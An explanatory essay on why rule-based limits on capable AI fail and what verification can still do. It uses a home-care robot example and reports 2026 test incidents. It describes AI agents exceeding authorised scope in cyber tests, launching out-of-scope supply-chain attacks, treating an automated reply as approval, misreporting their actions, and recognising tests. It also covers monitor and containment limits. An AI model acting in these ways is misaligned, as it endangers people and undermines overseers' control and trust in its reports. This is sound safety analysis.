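Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on any list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to advertising heroin so that people will take it willingly. After each new ban, the AI seems to behave well until its abilities grow again.

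In symbols, the system maximises a score U_i, and its best available act X_i turns out to be harmful. The programmers subtract a penalty D_i that covers X_i:

U_{i+1} = U_i − D_i.

The system then looks for the act with the highest U_{i+1}. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned act probably scored well. Similar acts usually share whatever made it score well, so the system will probably choose one of them next.

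Suppose developers score the home-care robot on how rarely the woman falls. She mostly falls while moving between her bed and her powered wheelchair, so the robot leaves the wheelchair across the room. The developers add a rule that the wheelchair must stay within her reach, and the robot stops charging it. They add a rule about charging, and the robot starts telling her she looks tired whenever she wants to get up, so she spends her days in bed even though the robot has followed every rule.

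The argument holds only if the system chooses acts for their consequences, or runs some similar search, in a setting too complicated for people to check all the neighbouring acts. People must also be unable to define exactly what they want. Chess is complicated, but a chess program can recognise a win exactly, so its programmers don't need an endless series of bans. Businesses also work around bans, often switching to the closest legal alternative when a government outlaws a profitable practice.

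A similar failure is specification gaming, in which a system meets a measured target but violates the intent behind it. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that marks a task complete without solving it.

### Why a harder search is more dangerous

Suppose a robot can think of 1,000 plans for an afternoon, 100 of them harmful. Its rules block 95 of the harmful plans and none of the others, which leaves 905 plans, five of them harmful. If the robot chose at random, it would pick a harmful plan about 0.55 per cent of the time (5/905). If it always takes the highest-scoring plan, it picks a harmful one whenever one of those five scores highest.

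How often that happens depends on whether harm improves the score. If harm and score were unrelated, the chance that the best plan is harmful would again be 0.55 per cent. But a harmful plan may score well by saving the time and effort that a careful plan takes. Suppose each harmful plan has a 10 per cent chance of being a shortcut that outscores every harmless plan. The chance that at least one of the five is a shortcut is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

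A more capable robot might think of 10,000 plans, with the same share of harmful ones and rules that still block 95 per cent of them:

| | Less capable robot | More capable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Plans it can think of | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful plans that the rules miss | 5 of 905 | 50 of 9,050 |
| Chance that a random choice is harmful | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Chance that a harmful shortcut is available | 41% | 99.5% |

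The rules are as good as before, but the more capable robot will almost certainly choose a harmful plan. The rules would have to block 995 of the 1,000 harmful plans to bring the chance back down to 41 per cent. Even this comparison overstates how well the rules would work, because people wrote them before anyone had imagined most of the new plans.

### Consequences people cannot follow

People could review each plan instead of relying on rules. For example, a nurse could read the robot's plan every morning and cross out anything harmful. This works only while she can predict the plan's effects. Once she can't, she can either approve plans on trust, which leaves the robot to set its own limits, or refuse everything she doesn't understand, which wastes the abilities that made the robot worth having.

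If a robot's score depends on a person's approval, its search for high-scoring plans also favors plans that person will approve. The harmful plans that get through will therefore tend to be ones whose harm the person can't see. Syed and colleagues add that people check an agent far less often than it acts, so a mistake can persist through many steps. They also list approval fatigue as a risk when people must approve an agent's actions.

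### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of this concern. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective covers only J of them (J < L). The person's true utility U(s) increases with every attribute. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, prevents all the attributes from rising indefinitely, and each attribute k has a lowest possible value b_k.

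Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps raising its score on its objective until the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective must end at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase something in its objective, and raise its score further.

In one example, the model describes a service that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds illustrative starting values and uses zero as the minimum for each attribute.

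| | Start | Highest true utility | Highest objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Quality of engagement | 2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity of content | 6.8 | 5 | 0 |
| Community well-being | 6.8 | 5 | 0 |
| System's objective | 4 | 10 | 14.1 |
| True utility | 17.6 | 20 | 14.1 |

At first, true utility rises along with the objective, as the system's designers hoped. Later, the objective keeps rising but true utility falls below where it started. Designers who watched only the objective would see steady improvement.

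The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, a robot that keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push utility below any level u, whichever attributes its designers included.

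The theorem is about incomplete objectives, not incomplete lists of forbidden acts, but a limit can be modelled as a higher minimum b_k. For example, a rule might guarantee the woman two hours of company a day. If every omitted attribute had an acceptable minimum, the loss would be bounded however hard the robot optimised. Any omitted attribute without one would still fall as low as it could go, so the limits protect only the attributes that someone thought to set them for.

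Real robots may not meet the theorem's assumptions. They often settle for a plan that is good enough, and people can change the robots' objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly changing the objective can help, as can preventing the robot from affecting the attributes the objective omits. At each update, the person sets the objective to include the J attributes that matter most then. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world only slightly between updates, utility keeps rising until the most important J + 1 attributes matter equally. For these updates to work, the robot must not act faster than people can respond, and it must not stop them from changing its objective. Both conditions are harder to guarantee for a more capable robot.

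An objective can also go wrong by including too much. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the designers mistakenly give the system a small reward for an intermediate step that is useful only as a means to its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the system must then wait a very long time. Staying at the intermediate step earns M/20 on average, which is more than the goal earns once the wait is counted, so the system stays there permanently. Its true reward there is −1 per time step. A home-care robot with a small bonus for charging its battery might similarly stay at its dock while the woman it cares for waits for lunch.

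### Reasons to expect limits to hold

A more capable system may also understand a rule better. A good human carer told to "keep the wheelchair within reach" knows to keep the battery charged too, and a capable robot could work this out. Google's newest planner for robots followed safety instructions far more reliably than the version released a few months earlier.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on the Arbital essay that maximising a goal while banning some bad solutions "looks totally doomed", but for that reason he expected nobody to build such a system. Developers could instead build one that doesn't maximise any explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably search for a maximum anyway. If Christiano is right, the calculation with 10,000 plans applies to a machine that sensible developers wouldn't build.

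A system can understand a rule without following it. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the AI company Anthropic called Mythos its "best-aligned model" to date but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared Mythos to a skilled mountain guide, who can lead climbers into more dangerous places. If a new robot breaks its rules half as often as the old one but does ten times as much harm each time, the expected harm is five times as great.

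People can set other limits without foreseeing particular plans. The force limiter on the robot's wrist, for example, blocks every plan that involves crushing the woman's arm, including plans nobody has imagined. It does not prevent harm done without force, such as by persuading her to stay in bed.

### Where AI systems outpace their overseers

A recent cybersecurity test shows how people can misjudge what a system can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

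AISI had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models found their own routes. However, they ran without their cyber safeguards, and the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

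Robots are much further behind. In the tests of safety filters described earlier, robot models working without a filter completed between about half and two-thirds of their simulated household tasks, which included putting a banana in a bowl, something most adults would rarely fail to do. For now, people can usually judge the movements of a robot's arm better than the robot can. Planning is different because a robot's planner may be a language model, and language models are improving quickly.

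### Staying within authorised scope

An agent's authorised scope is the set of tasks, tools and targets that people have permitted. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. It defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When the models were questioned afterwards, their answers often didn't acknowledge the cheating.

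AISI reports that when it compared seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks, some of the agents took action against real people and organisations. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack, but did not explicitly cover how they could use the open internet. OpenAI notes that AISI considers this missing limit a possible contributing cause.

The difficulty of the task may also have contributed. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI says that faults in the setup sometimes led agents to believe wrongly that no permitted solution existed. One agent "kept searching for a way through", and AISI had not anticipated how severe its actions would be. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, since the agent kept searching and found actions that the instructions did not mention.

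In September, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it ran before the model's public release. AISI counted how often models completed supply-chain attacks on simulated targets outside their scope. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0 per cent for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the software that normally blocks such activity, and the test involved no live systems.

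AISI then reworded the instructions to limit the scope to a list of local systems, but the model still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside the list. The rule covered this act, so the nearest unblocked strategy can't explain it. An allowed list guards against unforeseen acts only if the system obeys it or another mechanism enforces it.

The rates for the three models don't separate a model's willingness to attack from its skill. GPT-5.5 may have completed no attacks partly because it was less able to. But GPT-6 Astra also engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the other two, so the models differed in more than how many attacks succeeded. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

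OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite. One measures whether a model goes beyond its scope when a task is difficult or impossible, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra never did. Another simulated more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks and produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts.

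| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack in simulation | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI: exceeded its scope on a hard or impossible task | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI: serious warnings in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI built its scope test after agents escaped from one of its evaluations in July. Its training may have fixed the kind of failure the test measures but not others. The models may also behave better when they recognise a test. A score of zero on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will respect its scope elsewhere. AISI says that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an urgent open problem.

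### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also did worse than its predecessor on deception, and in some tests it misreported what it had done.

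According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission. It was also less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Persistence makes an agent useful on hard tasks, but it also keeps the agent looking for a way to finish when no permitted one remains.

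Mint also describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, even though it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, that delay limits how quickly an agent can safely change things.

In November, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2, which describes its safety tests. In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming less reliable as the models become more capable.

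### From software agents to robots

The rates themselves don't apply to robots. AISI gave its models cybersecurity tasks and switched off a safeguard, so a rate of 29.2 per cent doesn't mean a home-care robot would exceed its scope on 29 per cent of its errands. The robot also has one body and moves slowly enough for people to watch, while a software agent can take many steps before anyone looks.

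Some of the failures could still appear in a robot whose planner is a similar model. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack, and an automatic message told it to rely on its own judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning showed it suspected that no person had replied. A home-care robot might ask the woman it cares for whether it may throw out some old letters, hear "do whatever you think best" from the television, and throw them out. A rule that requires her consent needs a reliable way to check that she gave it and that it covered that act.

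A limit can also fail because the system is wrong about its situation. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. A robot that believed it was still in its developers' test flat could treat a real person's medicine as a prop.

A robot's body gives it other ways to get around a limit. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots could gather material resources or alter their surroundings to reduce human oversight, and give the small-scale example of a robot that sweeps rubbish under a rug. These examples are hypothetical, and researchers have not yet published rates for robots comparable to those from AISI's tests.

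A robot can also act through people and other devices. If a map limit keeps the home-care robot off the stairs, the robot could still ask the woman's grandson to fetch something from the attic, or order a replacement online. It would stay within its movement limit, but the boy might fall from the attic ladder. The robot's designers would need to apply the permissible action range to its requests and purchases as well as its movements.

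## Whether a program can check that a system will do no harm

If people can't foresee what a capable robot will do, they might want a program to check it. The program would read the home-care robot's software, work out what the robot might do in the woman's home, and approve the robot only if none of that would harm her. Alfonseca and colleagues (preprint 2016, journal version 2021) proved that no program can do this correctly for every possible robot. They concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The proof is correct, but it supports a much narrower conclusion.

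### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten will finish, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number will run for ever. Even some very small programs are much harder to judge. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others of that size seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. Watching such a machine can't prove that it will run for ever, because it might stop at the next step.

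The halting problem is to find one method that works for all programs. Given any program and any input, it must finish and correctly answer whether the program would halt. In 1936, Alan Turing and, independently, Alonzo Church proved that no such method exists. A common version of the argument has three steps:

1. Suppose somebody has written the method as a program called Halts(P, I), which reports whether program P halts on input I.
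2. Write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and uses Halts to find out what P would do with its own text as input. If the answer is that P halts, Contrary loops for ever. If the answer is that P runs for ever, Contrary stops at once.
3. Give Contrary its own text. If Halts reports that Contrary halts, it runs for ever. If Halts reports that it runs for ever, it halts.

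Halts gives the wrong answer about Contrary either way, so a correct version of Halts can't exist. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable, meaning that no single method solves every case. People can still solve many cases one by one. In 2024, for example, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined whether each of the remaining five-state machines halts.

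### From halting to harm

Let R be a robot's program and D its input, which describes the state of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D) that must determine, for every R and D, whether running R on D will harm humans. A second function blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it if the answer is no.

To show that Harm can't exist, they construct a program called HaltHarm(T, I), which does two things in order:

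1. It runs program T on input I.
2. It harms a human being.

T only calculates, so the first step hurts nobody. The program reaches the second step only if T finishes. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = yes if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone who had a working version of Harm could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In the woman's home, HaltHarm might be a program that runs a long calculation and, if it ends, closes the robot's gripper on her arm as hard as it can. To predict whether the program will hurt her, a checker has to predict whether the calculation will end.

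This shows that Harm must fail for some programs, but a care robot might never run any of them. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence's program can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program on any input. They also assume that the world can supply any such input and that the system has at least one instruction that harms humans. If the system acts on whatever it runs, the halting problem arises even for one fixed program, because its possible inputs include every pair of T and I.

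*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, disputes this assumption. It argues that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but CSER doesn't think this makes people unpredictable in principle.

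A robot that can run any calculation also doesn't have to let every calculation control its arm. It could run T in its memory forever without sending a command to its motors.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved the more general result that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial property that depends only on what they compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, no general method can tell whether a program accepts exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence and conclude that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

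Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on how a program computes its answers. For example, it does not cover the number of internal states in a Turing machine, which a program can easily count. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligence and morality partly depend on speed. A robot that took a week to decide whether to call an ambulance would hardly be moral, even if it decided correctly. Since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same answers, Rice's theorem alone can't show that properties that depend on speed are undecidable.

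Fox concludes that the question is open. He doesn't provide a check for intelligence or morality, and he points out that properties that Rice's theorem doesn't cover can also be undecidable. His objection weakens the claim about recognising superintelligence more than the claim about harm, because the argument about harm uses HaltHarm to reduce the halting problem directly to the question of harm, without Rice's theorem.

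### Checks that the proof leaves possible

Engineers usually want to check one particular program. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Its behaviour is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) proves that no general procedure can verify that an agent will always follow a given set of rules. Jilk accepts that people could prove it by hand for a particular agent, but he expects this to be very laborious. They would need a new proof after every change to the code, such as a monthly update to the home-care robot's software. For an agent that learns, the proof would also have to cover every possible history of what it perceives.

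A time limit also removes the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts within a million steps, a checker can run it for a million steps. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has L bits, the question of harm is decidable in principle, because a checker could test all 2^L possible inputs. But even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, which gives more than 10^3,000 possible images, too many for any computer to test.

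The problem returns with AI agents, because they run a model repeatedly and may never finish. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They would allow perhaps 32 final states, so that specialists could examine each one. For a home-care robot, these states would have to be physically safe, so the counter could not just stop it halfway through a lift. The robot could still cause harm after it stopped, for example if it had left a blanket on a heater.

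A checker that judges one action at a time doesn't have to predict what the robot's program will do. Jilk describes a "deontological governor" that compares each proposed action with a set of rules, taking into account what the robot has already perceived and done. If the rules don't allow the action, the governor substitutes one that they do allow. Melo and colleagues describe a similar filter that replaces a rejected output with a safe default. Both resemble the safety filters that engineers use for motion.

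Suppose a robot with a force limiter in its wrist runs HaltHarm. If T halts, the program sends a command to crush the woman's arm, but the limiter caps the force, whether or not anyone knew that T would halt. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is about predicting harm, and engineers can sometimes prevent a particular harm without predicting it.

Jilk identifies two weaknesses in governors. The rules must prevent the robot from tampering with its own governor, and such a rule may be hard to write in a form that a program can apply. The halting problem also arises again if the robot proposes to install a new program, because the governor must then judge what that program will do. Developers could require every new program to run under the same governor, but Jilk doubts whether a checker could always tell if the robot had installed the governor properly.

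### The cost of refusing doubtful cases

A sound check can refuse any action it can't prove harmless. Process Online's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* reports that Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the containment proof, called the containment algorithm "unusable". This is true of an algorithm that must get every case right. If a check may refuse some harmless actions, developers can give it a deadline of, say, two seconds and have it refuse any action it hasn't approved by then.

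Because of the halting problem, a check that always finishes and never approves a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones. Otherwise it would be a perfect checker, which can't exist. It must refuse infinitely many harmless programs, because developers could add a finite list of exceptions to the check and make it perfect.

A checker that judges single actions may refuse some simply because it lacks time or information. Suppose the home-care robot proposes 1,000 actions in a week, 20 of them harmful. The table compares five possible checks.

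| Check | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses only actions it can prove harmful, here 15 of the 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Sound, and can prove 95% of the harmless actions safe | 0 | 49 |
| Sound, and can prove 60% of the harmless actions safe | 0 | 392 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 980 |

Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case, people will have to accept some errors when judging whether a machine is harmful. The last three checks err only by refusing something harmless. The paper's definition of containment excludes such checks because it requires a strategy that blocks harmful behaviour and allows everything else, which is a much stricter standard than keeping people safe.

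The woman might put up with 49 refusals a week if the robot were only leaving cups on a high shelf, but she could be in danger if one refusal concerned her heart medicine. Refusing doubtful actions is safe only when the robot has something safe to do instead, such as calling her nurse.

### Whether restricted programs would be too weak

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that developers could restrict what the program does. Engineers already use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, for tasks such as train scheduling. But Alfonseca and colleagues considered such methods too limited for a superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They thought a superintelligence would need this freedom to help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

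The use of a general-purpose programming language is a weak reason to think that a system can't be checked. Engineers use such languages every day to write programs whose behaviour they can predict, and CSER notes that researchers have verified an entire operating system. A time limit can also remove the halting problem without weakening the system. If developers stopped a program after 10^40 steps, it would always halt, but a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would take about 300 trillion years to reach the limit, so no user would notice it.

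But such a generous limit wouldn't make the program easier to check. Melo and colleagues want limits small enough for a computer to work through the possibilities, on the order of 2^80, or about 10^24. A limit that tight might well reduce what a system can do. Similarly, a robot that accepted only a few simple sensor readings would be easier to verify but less useful in a home.

Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore right that verification can make a system less useful, although the main obstacle to verifying today's systems is their size. CSER accepts that complex programs may have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice, even if they are predictable in principle.

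People already use programs that they can't prove are harmless. For example, nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out in the preprint. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because it is harder to make assumptions about programs that adapt through machine learning.

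### Broader claims that AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. He defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He writes that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they commit resources to it, but he knows of no proof that the control problem is solvable. He concludes that people can hope at best for "safer AI", which he considers insufficient when human survival is at stake.

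Yampolskiy concentrates on what he regards as the likely worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He points out that a solution to that problem would also cover easier ones. But even if people could never control such a system, they might still be able to control a home-care robot. Yampolskiy describes a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses as fully controllable.

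Yampolskiy also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to calling "Friendly AI", meaning safe and beneficial AI, impossible. Yudkowsky argues that this is a claim about every possible design, so one successful design would refute it. His objection is a good reason to keep the question open, but it doesn't show that such a design exists. Yampolskiy's demand for evidence is reasonable when a developer claims to have full control of a system.

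Others draw even broader conclusions from the halting problem. According to *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), artificial agents inherently cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. This goes too far, because a program can predict the outcome of some simple algorithms, such as a countdown, without running them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of mathematical proof that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But a system that is unpredictable on some inputs may still be predictable on those it receives in a particular home.

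Manuel Alfonseca thought full control would also be impossible for machines only as intelligent as people, and asked whether anyone could control a human being in all circumstances (Yuan, 2021). Nobody can, but families still hire human carers, relying on references and supervision. This is less reassuring for robots, because thousands may run the same software and share the same fault.

### Harm as the proof defines it

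The containment proof takes the harm specification as given. It assumes that people can state perfectly reliable control strategies in a programming language, and it represents harm by a single instruction, HarmHumans(). These simplifications make the impossibility result stronger, because it holds even if everyone agrees on what counts as harm. But someone still has to write a harm specification for the checks that remain possible.

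Melo and colleagues assume a "judge function" that marks each output as acceptable or unacceptable, and say defining it is the main practical difficulty. If the function ignored thirst, for example, the robot could pass every check while the woman became dehydrated.

Jilk shows how hard it is to specify even the rule "never kill a human". A list of ways to kill someone will never be complete, so a system could use the closest method that the list doesn't forbid, called a "nearest unblocked strategy". Developers could instead write "do not be the cause of a human's death", but they would have to define "cause". If a woman asks for a second glass of wine and later falls, it isn't obvious whether the robot that poured it caused the fall.

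Jilk also warns against proving the wrong thing. Suppose developers prove that a component always chooses to act well. The proof doesn't cover the software that turns those choices into movements, so a robot could provably choose to lift the woman gently and still drop her.

He concludes that researchers should stop using words such as "guarantee" when they discuss the safety of general AI. This is good advice for claims about outcomes, which depend on physics and on how people react, but it is too sweeping for some narrower claims. Engineers can prove that, if the hardware works as specified, a device limits the robot's grip to a certain force. To prove that the woman will come to no harm, they would also need an accurate model of her and her home.

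## Approving actions by proof or by a bound on the probability of harm

Suppose the woman has a headache and asks the home-care robot for one of the white tablets in the kitchen. The robot finds loose white tablets in a dish. They are probably her painkillers, but they could be her late husband's heart tablets. The robot's planner proposes to bring her one, and a separate check has to approve or refuse the action.

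The undecidability proof doesn't rule out a check that evaluates one action at a time and rejects any action whose acceptability is uncertain. Researchers have proposed such checks that don't depend on anyone understanding the planner. Some require a proof that the action meets a written standard, and others calculate an upper bound on the probability that it will cause harm.

### World model, harm specification and verifier

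*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts how the system's outputs will affect its surroundings. A harm specification, which the paper calls a safety specification, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses both to check the system or one of its outputs, and issues a certificate that other people can inspect.

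| Part | Takes in | Gives out | For the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The situation and a proposed action | Possible consequences and their probabilities | What the dish may contain and how each drug would affect her |
| Harm specification | A possible consequence | Whether it counts as harm, and how much risk of it is acceptable | At most a 5 per cent chance of a drug injury |
| Verifier | The action, the world model and the specification | A certificate, or none | Permission to bring the tablet, or a refusal |

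As with a safety filter for motion, people do not need to understand how the planner works. They still have to understand the world model, but that may be easier. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strong player's strategy. They accept that nobody can know in advance whether the world model will be easier to understand than the planner in a given field.

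They argue against relying on tests because tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably low, but other drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

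Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But the load on a bridge is much easier to model than a person's behaviour at home.

### From tests to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

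| Part | Weaker | Intermediate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| Harm specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logical formulas with terms that a neural network recognises | 7: everything people might want in every context |
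| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed |

On this scale, a robot constitution would be a level 2 specification. The temporal-logic rule against mixing bleach and ammonia would be closer to level 4, because a learned model has to recognise the bottles.

Strong guarantees start at verifier level 8, where people can stop the search early and know how much it has left uncovered. At level 9, the verifier may produce a formal proof. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. Developers could therefore let an AI system they don't trust search for proofs, because the checker would reject a faulty one. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a limit on any sound system of formal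 verification that more computing power can't remove.

Developers can use a precise model for one part of the problem and a looser one for another. For example, they might model the robot's arm exactly but only list what the woman might do during a lift, without saying how likely each action is. She might keep still, reach for the bed rail or twist away, and the verifier would approve the lift only if it was safe in every case. Developers then don't have to predict which of these she will do, but the more possibilities the model includes, the fewer lifts the verifier can approve.

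### A bound on the probability of harm

A proof is out of reach for the tablet, because the robot doesn't know what is in the dish. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied how a verifier could deal with this kind of uncertainty. Their verifier considers many theories of the world and gives each a weight, using Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

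Here τ is a theory and D is the data. The theory's weight depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicted the data. Each theory also gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the committee votes, the member who is right may lose. Using the highest estimate of harm from any member would be safe, but one member with an absurd theory could then block every action. The verifier therefore weights each theory by its plausibility. It picks the theory whose weight multiplied by its probability of harm is largest, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its bound.

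These are illustrative figures for the tablet:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her painkillers, and she has had none today | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Her painkillers, but she has already had a full dose | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0050 |
| Her late husband's heart tablets | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |

The products add up to 0.0357, so the average risk is about 3.6 per cent. A check using the average would approve the tablet under a 5 per cent limit. The heart-tablet theory has the largest product, so the cautious rule uses that theory's harm probability of 60 per cent and rejects the tablet.

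The reason the rule works is short. Let w\* and h\* be the weight and harm probability of the true theory, and w and h those of the theory the rule picks. The rule picks the largest product, so

w × h ≥ w\* × h\*.

If the true theory has the greatest weight, then w\* ≥ w and therefore h ≥ h\*, so the rule's estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

The true theory will eventually have the greatest weight if it is among the candidates and starts with a weight above zero, and if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes, and until then the rule can fail. If the heart-tablet theory had a weight of only 0.5 per cent, its product would be 0.003, and the rule would use 2 per cent as its bound and approve the tablet. That would be a dangerous mistake if the dish did contain heart tablets.

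Observations in a home aren't independent, because what the robot sees today depends partly on what it did yesterday. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a different rule. The verifier ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept. This bound holds at all times with a probability of at least

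1 − α/P(τ\*),

where P(τ\*) is the starting weight of the true theory.
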